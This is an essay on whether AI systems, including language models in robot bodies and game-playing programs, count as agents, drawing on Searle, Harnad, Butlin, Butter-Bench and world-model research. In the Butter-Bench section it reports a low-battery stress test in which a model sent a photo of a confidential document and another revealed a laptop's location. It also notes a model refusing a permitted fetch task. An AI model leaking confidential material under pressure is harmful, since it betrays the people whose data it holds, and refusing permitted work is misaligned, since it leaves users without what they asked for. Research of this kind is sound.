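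Microbiologists routinely freeze *E. coli* and revive it later, and nobody concludes that the bacterium was never an agent. Storing a copy of ChatGPT on a disk for years and then restarting it would likewise not show that the program has nothing to lose. A better test is whether a system has to work to keep going while it is running. ChatGPT does not, because its owners pay its running costs whatever text it produces.

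Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of digital agents. They calculate that a person working 40 hours a week would need about 500 million years to do the arithmetic behind GPT-3's summary of one short essay, and they doubt that anyone has reliable intuitions about what could emerge from computation on that scale. They are less sure that anyone should want a digital agent. A system that could create its own norms might accept the ones people gave it, but it could also revolt. They suggest that the lack of genuine agency in today's language models may be a safety feature.

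## Language models in robot bodies

Apart from any role in survival, a body might matter to agency because it could connect an agent's beliefs and desires to things in the world. On the standard theory of action, agents act on beliefs and desires, which have to be about something. A woman who goes to the cupboard for a cup wants a cup and believes there is one inside. If nothing in a language model is about cups, it cannot want one, however well it writes about them. Cameras and motors might supply the missing connection by bringing the model into contact with actual cups.

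### Searle's room and the robot reply

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass out when certain others come in, and he identifies them all by shape. The people outside call what they send in "questions" and what he sends back "answers", and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Unlike Block's objection to the table machine, Searle's argument does not depend on the program being simple, because a person could follow any formal rules without knowing what the symbols mean.

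According to the robot reply, the computer would understand if engineers put it inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle points out that by adding causal connections with the world, supporters of this reply concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He concludes that the robot has no beliefs or desires and moves only because of its wiring and program.

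The man in the robot is an agent who follows the rules intentionally. He also moves the robot's arm, but unintentionally, much as the woman who flips a switch alerts a burglar without meaning to. So if the robot hammers in a nail, the man inside doesn't intend the hammering. The remaining possibility is that the robot as a whole does.

Searle rejects a similar suggestion about the original room, that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. He replies that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He is assuming that a process someone carries out in his head cannot have beliefs that he lacks, which his opponents deny.

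Searle grants that we would find it irresistible to attribute beliefs and desires to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we should withdraw the attribution if we learned that a formal program explained the behaviour. On his view, facts about the mechanism can therefore override the evidence from embodied behaviour.

Searle's conclusion about language allows for agents that don't understand any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a sophisticated robot might have the desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding natural language. Searle would deny that a robot could have them merely by running a program, but his thought experiment illustrates only a failure to understand Chinese.

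### Words that lead only to other words

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts Searle's argument against programs that only converse, but thinks it need not apply to a robot. He compares such a program to someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary. Each word is defined by other words, so a reader who knew none of them at the start would never learn what any of them meant. At least some words must be connected to things in a way that doesn't depend on other words. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem.

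He therefore proposes the Total Turing Test, in which a candidate must do everything people can do with objects as well as with words, and people must be unable to tell its performance from a human's. For example, it must recognise a cup, pick it up and talk about it sensibly. The candidate may still look like a machine.

Harnad thinks this test is immune to Searle's argument because Searle can't do all of a seeing robot's work himself and still fail to see. In the Chinese room, he can do all of the computer's work and report that he understands nothing. With the robot, if he only receives symbols from the camera, the camera is still doing some of the work, and if he replaces the camera by looking for himself, he sees.

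This blocks Searle's argument without establishing that the robot sees or understands anything, and Harnad agrees that no such test can guarantee a mind. In *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?*, he ranks the test above one based on conversation alone and below one that also requires a brain like ours. He thinks the brain requirement is too strict, because nobody knows which facts about the brain matter. His own test requires a body but is still a test of behaviour, so it is closer to a thin criterion than it looks. Block's imaginary robot, which looks up a movement for every possible sensory history, would pass it.

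In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects indefinitely on the basis of hearsay. Language models have since gone further on hearsay than this suggests, though 15 minutes of small talk falls well short of the lifelong performance he has in mind. In *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs*, a 2026 blog post, Harnad explains their success as a kind of cheating, because they learned from text by countless people whose own words were grounded. He likens this text to crib notes. In *Vector Grounding?*, he allows that a language model "would have a shot at it" if it were also an autonomous robot that could learn to recognise and handle the things its most basic words refer to.

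Davidson (1990), in *Turing's test*, also objected that the interrogator cannot tell whether the machine means anything by its answers, because typed conversation leaves out the connection between words and things. He thought that to find out what a machine means, a judge must be able to observe how its words connect with a world they share. A traveller who hears villagers use the same word whenever a goat appears can begin to work out what it means because she can see the goat too. Similarly, if a robot reports that the milk is on the table, a judge in the same kitchen can check whether it is there.

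Thought about prime numbers may not need such connections, since nobody learns about numbers through physical contact. But this is little reason to doubt that thought about milk needs them, and most of what agents do involves particular things around them.

### From camera image to motor command

Engineers began connecting large language models to robots for practical reasons. Google's SayCan, from 2022, used a language model that received no images. For each skill on the robot's fixed list, the system multiplied the language model's estimate of how sensible the skill would be as a next step by a separately learned estimate of the chance that it would succeed from the robot's current position. Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3, and their estimated chances of success might be 0.1 and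 0.9. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

With PaLM-E, in 2023, Google's researchers converted camera images into the same numerical form as words, so that a picture could be part of the model's input. It still wrote its plans as text for other programs to carry out. Later that year Google DeepMind's RT-2 produced the movements as well, which made it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A typical VLA works like this:

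1. A camera takes a picture, and a neural network turns each patch of it into a list of numbers.
2. The model turns an instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", into lists of the same kind.
3. A large network, which engineers have usually pretrained on images and text from the internet, processes the two together.
4. The network outputs a movement. For an arm, this is often seven numbers: three for where the hand should go, three for how it should turn, and one for the gripper.
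5. An ordinary controller converts the movement into commands for the motors in the joints.
6. The camera takes another picture, and the cycle starts again.

Such a robot has physical sensors and motors and a closed loop of sensing and acting, but no living body.

Many companies divide the work between two models. A language model plans what to do next and interacts with people, while a vision-language-action model (VLA) works out the movements.

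The results so far depend heavily on the task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities and pick varied items in warehouses. Robots handle objects much less reliably outside such controlled settings. A robot built by the company Physical Intelligence can turn a key in a lock, but it succeeded only about 52% of the time on average across a set of difficult household challenges. The company's models can fold laundry and tidy up in homes they have never encountered, whereas most demonstrations involve tasks and settings that the robot has specifically trained for. Robots also tend to take three to ten times as long as people.

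Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave twelve general-purpose language models, from Anthropic and other companies, control of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. When the models had to choose each movement themselves, without a vision-language-action model (VLA), they completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better when a VLA proposed movements that they could accept, change or replace, but every one still did worse than the VLA alone.

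The ranking changed on three new tasks, none of which the VLA could complete by itself. Several newer models did better than the VLA, and one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, solved a significant portion of the tasks. Some older models followed the VLA about as often when it was failing as when it was succeeding, but Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 followed it much less once its proposals stopped working. This drop is more relevant to agency than a high score on familiar tasks, because it suggests the newer models' choices depended on whether a movement served the goal.

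### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray, but no arms. The robot only had to drive around, so it needed no vision-language-action model (VLA), and the test measured only planning. A low score could be due to the robot rather than the model controlling it, so Andon Labs also had people operate the same robot.

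At each step, the language model received information about the robot's surroundings, reasoned in text, and chose a tool. The tools let it drive a given distance, turn, take a photograph, consult a map, travel to a point on the map, wait, return to the charger, and exchange messages with people in the office. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page. Nobody had told them the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

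The full task was to respond to the request "pass the butter". The robot had to go to the kitchen, wait until someone confirmed that the butter was on board, take it to the person who had asked, wait again until they had picked it up, and return to the charger, all within 15 minutes. Five further tasks tested parts of this:

- finding packages near the exit
- working out from labels which package contained butter
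- noticing that the recipient was no longer at the desk marked on the map
- waiting for the recipient to confirm the pick-up before leaving
- reaching the kitchen in stages of at most four metres

Each model tried each task five times. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| | Find packages | Identify butter | Notice absence | Wait | Plan route | Full task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
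| Humans | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 40 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

With 30 attempts per model, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.1 by a single success, so the order of the leading models means little. The gap between the models and the people is too large to attribute to the small number of attempts. Unfamiliarity with the controls does not explain it either, since the interface suited the models better than the human operators, and the models were faster when they succeeded.

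The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected that the butter was in a paper bag, turned to get a better view, turned back too far, and gave up, saying "I'm lost! Time to go back to base and get my bearings". It scored nothing, although looking for more evidence was reasonable. In the route-planning task, models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% to luck, because failed attempts gradually moved the robot round a corner until the kitchen was within range. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch butter because it had no arms, even though it had been told in its instructions that people would put things on its tray.

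The social tasks went worst. No model ever dealt with the recipient's absence. In one attempt at the waiting task, Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and left for the charger six seconds later, without waiting for anyone to take it. People did not always succeed here either. Sharrock and colleagues report the human success rate as 67% in the results but 50% in a discussion of limitations, and suggest that the messaging system was partly at fault.

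All of these models date from 2025. Berman and colleagues tested newer ones on different robots, without human operators for comparison. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100, on eleven simulated tasks in which a model steered a four-legged robot by camera. A compass reading helped every model, which suggests they had trouble keeping track of which way the robot was facing. In a real office, no model could complete one loop of the corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot towards a glass door because it had seen its target reflected there. Andon Labs and Anthropic have since developed Drone-Bench, a similar test with drones.

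### Skill, goals and a dying battery

Physical skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency. Toddlers are agents, though they would do badly at every task in Butter-Bench, and few people would call a factory robot an agent just because it repeats a programmed weld extremely well thousands of times. Butter-Bench also shows that a robot's performance doesn't measure how much its body contributes. The people and the models used the same robot, so the people's success must have come from abilities they brought with them. They may have acquired those abilities by living in human bodies, but the comparison can't establish this.

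The way a system fails can still be evidence about its goals. If Grok 4's goal had been for the recipient to have the butter, and it had tracked whether he had taken it, it would have waited. A goal of announcing its arrival and then docking predicts its behaviour better. But it might instead have had the right goal and a false belief that the delivery was complete. Dennett's method allows both interpretations, and telling them apart would take more trials in different circumstances.

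Some of Berman and colleagues' tasks come closer to such a trial. In one, the model had to notice and compensate for secret distortions of its steering commands. In another, invisible walls blocked the direct route to a visible goal. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, an agent would adapt to such changes. The models adapted unevenly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15% on the invisible walls and its successor scored 3%, although the successor was much better at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn. A low score on this kind of task is stronger evidence against agency than a failure to deliver butter, but only for that environment. The same model might adapt well when a computer program it is running returns an error.

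Motors give a system new ways to pursue a goal without supplying the goal. In Butter-Bench, each model was prompted that it was an office manager and should be helpful, and a person then gave it a task. Anyone who doubts that a chatbot has its own goals has the same reason to doubt it when the chatbot controls a robot.

The robot did have one apparent need, to recharge. During early development, its battery ran low while the charging dock was faulty. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was in control, produced pages of increasingly wild text. It announced that the system had achieved consciousness, wrote notes from a therapy session about its anxiety over docking, and composed a musical about its failure to charge. The model was trying to charge because every message it received was an instruction to redock, though its text might look like an organism's fear of starvation. The musical did nothing to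 get the battery charged, and Andon Labs could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Like a human author, a language model can write a convincing death scene without being in danger, and its training data includes many such scenes.

Andon Labs later deliberately ran a test with a low battery, in which researchers made models believe that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for pictures of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the screen but revealed where the laptop was. Finding out whether the battery mattered to either model would require comparing these responses with what the same model did when fully charged. Even if they differed, the reason might only be that the model thought a robot with a flat battery could not do its job.

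### Learning by acting

A language model first learns from text and receives a body afterwards. Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argue in *Generating meaning* (2024) that this order is backwards. They rely on active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an organism constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the organism can revise its expectations or act to make the prediction come true. It can also act to find out more, as when someone shakes a box to hear what is inside. An animal therefore learns what its own actions will lead to, and its concepts develop from this knowledge. Understanding a table, for example, partly means expecting that it will hold a plate and that walking into it will hurt.

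A learner that has only text depends on records made by other people. It might learn from them that boxes rattle, but it did not choose which box to shake. Making such choices helps a learner separate causes from mere associations. A model may read that people carry umbrellas on wet days, whereas a child who opens one indoors discovers that it does not bring rain.

This argument leaves open whether language models can represent causes, because people often write about causes and experiments. But it explains why attaching a robot to a finished model might change less than one would expect. Engineers train many VLAs largely on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, so even these models do much of their learning from people's actions rather than their own. Google DeepMind adapted Gemini ER 1.5 for reasoning about the physical world, but it did no better on Butter-Bench than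 the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is only weak evidence that such training adds little, because there were so few attempts and it is somewhat uncertain which model Gemini ER 1.5 is based on.

A system can also learn from its own actions without a change to its parameters. Berman and colleagues asked models to steer a robot down an L-shaped hallway by writing out every command in advance, with a map but no camera. Most did badly at first and improved after a few practice runs, though Claude Mythos Preview needed only one. This learning was limited, since neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a longer course even after 20 runs. But the models still learned from the results of their actions, which a passive reader of text cannot do.

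The hallway existed only in a simulator. This should make no difference if the loop of sensing and acting is what matters, because a simulated robot's commands determine what its simulated camera shows next. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that virtual bodies can support cognition as physical ones do. Harnad would object that a simulated aeroplane does not fly. But a model steering through a simulated maze does find or miss its exit, and the model's word "wall" could be connected with the walls it encounters there.

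Sharrock and colleagues used a real office because simulators are a poor guide to messy surroundings and to people. Simulators can also be paused, unlike the physical world. Berman and colleagues paused theirs while the models worked, because balancing a legged robot directly takes about 83 commands a second and current language models can produce one every few seconds at best. These differences are good reasons to doubt that a simulator shows how a robot will perform, but poor reasons to deny agency to whatever is acting inside it, since an agent can be very slow.

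Software agents strengthen the reply, because their surroundings need not be simulated. A language agent that edits a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again is acting on real files, and its actions determine what it reads next. Engineers can also train a model on the results of such attempts, which makes its learning less passive. If agency requires a closed loop, a language agent can have one without a robot body. But files don't give it contact with most of the things it writes about, so although it can check whether a function returns the wrong number, it has to rely on someone else's report that the butter is in the paper bag.

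## Game-playing programs with internal models and no body

AlphaZero does not depend on other people's reports, because it deals only with a game board and always has the full position as input. DeepMind introduced the program in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs in all three. It cannot converse, so it would fail the Turing test. It also has no body, except in the sense that it belongs to a closed loop in which each move affects the positions it faces next. Anyone who thinks AlphaZero is an agent must be using another criterion, and the obvious candidate is its ability to represent what its moves will lead to.

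The program chooses a move as follows:

1. A neural network receives the current position. It gives each legal move a probability of being worth trying, and estimates who is likely to win.
2. A search procedure picks a promising move and uses the rules of the game to work out the position that would result. It then does the same for a likely reply, and so on.
3. When the search reaches a position it has not yet considered, the network estimates who is likely to win from there. The search adds this estimate to its record for every move on the way.
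4. After many repetitions, the program plays the move that the search has explored most, which is usually the one that leads to the best positions.

After practice games, training brings the network's estimates closer to the actual results and its suggestions closer to the moves the search selected. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) points out that programmers gave AlphaZero the rules and the basic structure of the board. It had to learn for itself which positions are good.

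### Learning what an action is worth

AlphaZero's training is a form of reinforcement learning, and computer scientists routinely call any program that learns this way an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that they are right. He first contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program receives an example, gives an answer and is then corrected. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

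In reinforcement learning, the program is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The new state depends partly on what the program did. Nobody tells it which action would have been correct, and an action that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach a large reward later. Butlin's main example is a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It estimated Q(s, a), the total reward it could expect after taking action a in state s, and corrected its estimates using the error

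R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program can go left and get 1 point, or go right for nothing and find 10 points in the next room. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at 0, and let each correction change an estimate by half the error. When the program first picks up the 10 points, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it goes right, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for going right rises to 2.25. Going left earns only 1 point, so the program now rates going right higher, although that move itself has never earned a point.

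Butlin builds on the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, a state of its visual system becomes connected to pecking because that state is correlated with the pellets' presence. Dretske thought this was enough for the pecking to count as action. But AlexNet meets the same conditions, because it learned to answer "panda" when it was in a state correlated with pictures of pandas. Butlin objects that AlexNet merely performs a function, as a heart does, and has no goal.

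He therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. This means that information about how the system's outputs affect its later inputs must influence the process, and that the process must serve to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions. On Butlin's view, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of a process of this kind. The condition excludes AlexNet, and it also excludes a program that plans with a model its programmers supplied but never learns anything. Language models trained only to predict the next word fail too, because their predictions during training do not affect the text they see next. (Chatbots need separate treatment, since developers now add reinforcement learning.)

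Butlin does not discuss AlphaZero, but it appears to pass his test for agency. Like a mere planner, it relies on supplied rules, but it also learns from the results of its own games, so a move can count as good because of a win 40 moves later.

### Acting for reasons

The Atari program repeats what has worked, without representing what its action will bring about. AlphaZero searches through moves that could follow the one it is considering. If taking a pawn would let its opponent capture its queen, the search finds the capture, and the program plays a different move. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin claims that systems which search ahead with a model are capable of what "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

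This is close to the standard theory of action. AlphaZero has something like a belief about what will follow from a move and something like a preference between outcomes, and together they cause the move. They do so through a comparison of alternatives, which is how reasons ought to work, whereas the climber's intention loosened his grip by making him nervous. The preference is the weakest part of the analogy. Winning counts as success because of how AlphaZero was trained, and losing does it no harm, so Barandiaran and colleagues would deny that it has any norms of its own. Butlin sets aside biological theories of agency like theirs, so his argument is unlikely to persuade someone who already holds one.

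*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines an agent, natural or artificial, by one essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. AlphaZero has this ability within its games. The Atari program seems to lack it, because its estimates record how good an action is but not what the action leads to. Butlin counts both as agents.

Butlin also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues, who generally deny that a program is still an agent once its training stops. He thinks it is, because its actions still result from the right kind of learning. His view is the more natural one for AlphaZero, which would otherwise count as an agent during training but not in a match afterwards.

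But giving so much weight to history has odd consequences. Suppose engineers record what a reinforcement learner does in every state and use supervised learning to train a copy that does the same. Butlin says the copy is not an agent. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. History does matter to what some things are, since a foot-shaped dent in the sand is not a footprint if the rain made it. But it is harder to believe that two programs could run the same search, for the same moves, and only one of them would be acting.

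Butlin bases agency on a system's history rather than its present reasoning because he wants to count the Atari program as an agent but not AlexNet, and the Atari program does hardly more reasoning before it acts than AlexNet does. Someone less sure that the Atari program is an agent could say that looking ahead and choosing accordingly is enough for agency, however the system came to do it. This would be a thick criterion, because it concerns how the system works, but it would not require a body.

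### Reading the board inside a network

The network that Li and colleagues trained on the game Othello represents the board but does not play to win. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player can't tell which moves are legal without knowing the current colour of every disc, which may have changed several times.

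The network, a small version of the kind used for language, received games as lists of squares, such as "E3, D6", and learned to predict the next square. Its designers gave it no rules and no information about the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Another learned from about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games that included C5 was still only 0.02%, so it could not have been repeating memorised games.

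To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe. A probe is a separate, much smaller program that learns to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Here, the probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares for the network trained on random games, and 9.4% for the one trained on championship games. Because a probe might work out the board by itself, the researchers also tried it on an untrained network. It misclassified about 25% of squares or more, which suggests that most of the information came from what the trained networks had learned.

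A probe can show that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations until the probe classified, for example, a white disc as black. If the network used this information to choose moves, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc there. In 1,000 such tests, the edited network's list of legal moves contained 0.12 errors on average when judged against the altered position, compared with 2.68 for its original list. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that could never occur in a real game, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

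These edits are good evidence of representation in the sense that matters here, because they show that the internal state can be wrong, and that when it is, the network's predictions are wrong too. The state also depended to some extent on the recorded moves. In one example, the next layer of the network changed the edited disc back to its original colour, which matched those moves, and the edit held only after the researchers repeated it in later layers.

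Li and colleagues first found that a simple linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, could not read the board reliably, and they concluded that the representation must be complicated. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that a linear probe reads the board easily if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Simple vector arithmetic is then enough to edit the network's representation of the board. Investigators can therefore overlook a representation if they expect the system to divide up the world as people do.

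The result holds for more than one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they all learned the layout of the board, with very similar internal features. By contrast, in Søgaard's work with Rajcic, a program could not identify from networks' weights which task they had learned. The experiments used different methods, but for now there is much better evidence that networks represent the state of a game than that they represent a goal.

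### Complete and incomplete models

A network might contain an accurate picture of many positions without having one consistent picture of the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two senses of "world model". A network has one in the weak sense if an investigator can read the state of its world from its activations. It has one in the strong sense if it has a coherent model that causally affects what it does and helps it deal with new situations. Coherence requires, for example, that when two series of moves lead to the same position, the network allows the same continuations after both.

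Tests in 2024 found a coherent model of the game in an Othello network trained on random games, but not in one trained on championship games. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes that a network learns only as much of its world's structure as it needs to predict its training data. Experts avoid most legal moves, so a network can predict their play fairly well without learning exactly which moves are legal. The amount of data may matter too, since Li and colleagues' random set was nearly 180 times the size of their championship set. For large language models in general, most of the evidence supports internal models only in the weak sense, although they may have coherent models of subjects that their training data cover densely.

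The network with the better model of Othello learned from games in which nobody was trying to win. It is not an agent by Butlin's standard, because in training its predictions never affected the next position and it did not play for either side. Even the championship network learned from the losers' moves as well as the winners', so it predicts how people play rather than trying to beat them. Representing a world is therefore not sufficient for agency. AlphaZero has a better claim to agency because it uses its model to choose between moves according to the positions they lead to.

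### A proof that general agents need a model

AlphaZero's programmers gave it a model of the game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a system succeeds at a sufficiently wide range of goals, an accurate model of its environment must be recoverable from its choices, whatever the system's design.

The term "world model" is still ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. The Othello probes read off the current state of the board, but Richens and colleagues mean something that predicts change, namely the probability that taking action a in state s will lead to state s′. They assume the following:

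- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any one to any other. At least two actions are available, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent can always see which state it is in, and follows a fixed rule with no randomness.
- Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. The number n is the goal's depth.
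- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

Suppose that, in a computer game, a heavy door opens 80% of the time when someone pushes it, and then swings shut. An observer who does not know this figure can recover it from the agent's choices:

1. Offer the agent two ways to succeed. It can begin by pressing a red button, and must then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times. Or it can begin by pressing a green button, and must have the door open more than k times out of ten.
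2. Note which button it presses.
3. Repeat this for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and find where the agent switches from green to red.

When k is 7, green gives a 68% chance of success and red gives 32%. When k is 8, green gives 38% and red gives 62%. A perfect agent therefore switches at 8, and the observer estimates the probability as 8/10, or 0.8. The agent never has to say what it expects the door to do. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, and the theorem limits how far this can mislead the observer. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

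|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose the agent is always at least 80% as likely to succeed as a perfect agent, so that δ is 0.2, and can deal with goals of depth 101, which is enough for 50 pushes of the door. The error is then at most

√[ (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (100 × 0.8) ] = √0.004 ≈ 0.06

so the estimate must lie between about 0.74 and 0.86. Even an agent with only a tenth of a perfect agent's chance of success would give an equally accurate estimate if this held for goals of depth 801. Long-range goals therefore require an accurate model even of agents that usually fail at them. The agent can still be ignorant of very rare events, because the error may be large compared with a tiny probability.

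Real systems are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless. Their procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the proof to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that the agent need only succeed at goals with two alternatives, a much smaller set of goals.

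### Why short-sighted agents escape

The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any useful estimate of the probabilities from such an agent, even if it always makes the best choice. If its goal is to have the door open now, it only has to rank pushing above knocking, and it will push whether the chances of success are 80% and 10% or 2% and 1%. For goals with several steps, ranking the actions is no longer enough, because the agent has to weigh one combination of chances against another.

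A thermostat is short-sighted in this way. It must be wired so that closing the switch warms a cold room, but how quickly the room warms makes no difference to what it does. This fits the intuition that very little goes on inside it. AlphaZero looks far ahead, but the theorem doesn't cover it either, because it has only one goal. An observer can learn from its moves which positions it rates as better for winning, but cannot ask it to lose a rook exactly three times.

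The theorem makes the contrast between thin and thick conceptions less sharp. A purely behavioural criterion could require an agent to succeed at many different goals that each take many steps. This criterion would be thin, but every system that met it would also contain a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense. If they are right, sufficiently demanding behaviour at least partly settles the question of representation. The question of bodies remains open, because the proof doesn't mention motors or metabolism, and the environment in the experiment was a randomly generated table of probabilities.

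### Information in a policy and representation in use

Whether an agent contains a world model depends on what "contain" means. A passenger can work out how fast trains go from a railway timetable and a map, but the timetable neither represents nor uses their speed. Similarly, an observer might be able to calculate a probability from an agent's choices even if no state of the agent stands for that probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They say they have proved that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or knows anything about its environment.

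Block's table shows how large the gap could be. The proof applies to anything with the right policy, including a robot that looks up each movement in a list. The list need not be very long, because the procedure poses only a small share of the possible goals. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If each required 50 attempts, about 100,000 stored first choices, plus some directions for getting around, would cover every goal the observer poses. Whoever filled in the table would need to know the probabilities, but the robot would only look up its next movement.

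Cifuentes's extension produces an equally strange case. An agent to which all states look the same can still do as well as possible at the goals in the proof by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random until it succeeds. It may even achieve its goal without knowing it. The first choice has to reflect the right probability, but making it is more like placing a well-judged bet than navigating. Cifuentes notes that the result might no longer hold if the agent also had to be quick.

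The number of entries needed helps answer this objection, much as it did for conversation. An agent that could achieve every goal up to some depth would need far more than 100,000 entries, because the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. No real system could store them all, so it would have to choose using something more compact. The obvious possibility is a model of the environment that it consults when planning, although a large collection of rules of thumb might do nearly as well. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look for a representation inside a capable system, but finding one is a separate task.

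The Othello experiments show how to test whether a system uses its internal model. Li and colleagues changed the internal state that seemed to represent the board, and the network's predictions changed to match. Richens and colleagues worry that this method may be circular, because expecting a system to respond sensibly to such edits assumes that it already has a causal model. This would be a serious problem if researchers took the response for granted, but the Othello network could have ignored the edits or produced nonsense, and it did neither. The network pursues no goal, however, and the theorem concerns systems that pursue many goals but may not use their models. Editing the activations of a program that plans would test whether a system that pursues goals also uses its model.

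AlphaZero is easier to assess because its programmers know that its search uses the rules of the game. The rules are outside the neural network, but this should not matter if the question is whether the whole system is an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes a similar point about systems that keep a map or a simulation in a file and use it when needed.

### Robots that used the world as their model

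In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks began building robots at MIT that had no central model of their surroundings. He gave them layers of simple behaviour, each of which connected sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer moved the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could detect. Higher layers could influence lower ones, but no part of the robot assembled the sensor readings into a map and planned a route on it. In "Intelligence without representation", Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, since a robot can look to see where a chair is instead of relying on a stored position that may be out of date.

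Brooks's robots got around cluttered rooms, which AlphaZero cannot do. They are strong evidence that competent behaviour in the physical world does not require a central world model. But Brooks made the much bolder claim that all intelligent behaviour could arise without one, and Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to him. They admit that later systems seemed to support him, including robots controlled by large neural networks with no explicit model. They reply that such a network must have learned an implicit model if it can achieve a wide range of long-term goals.

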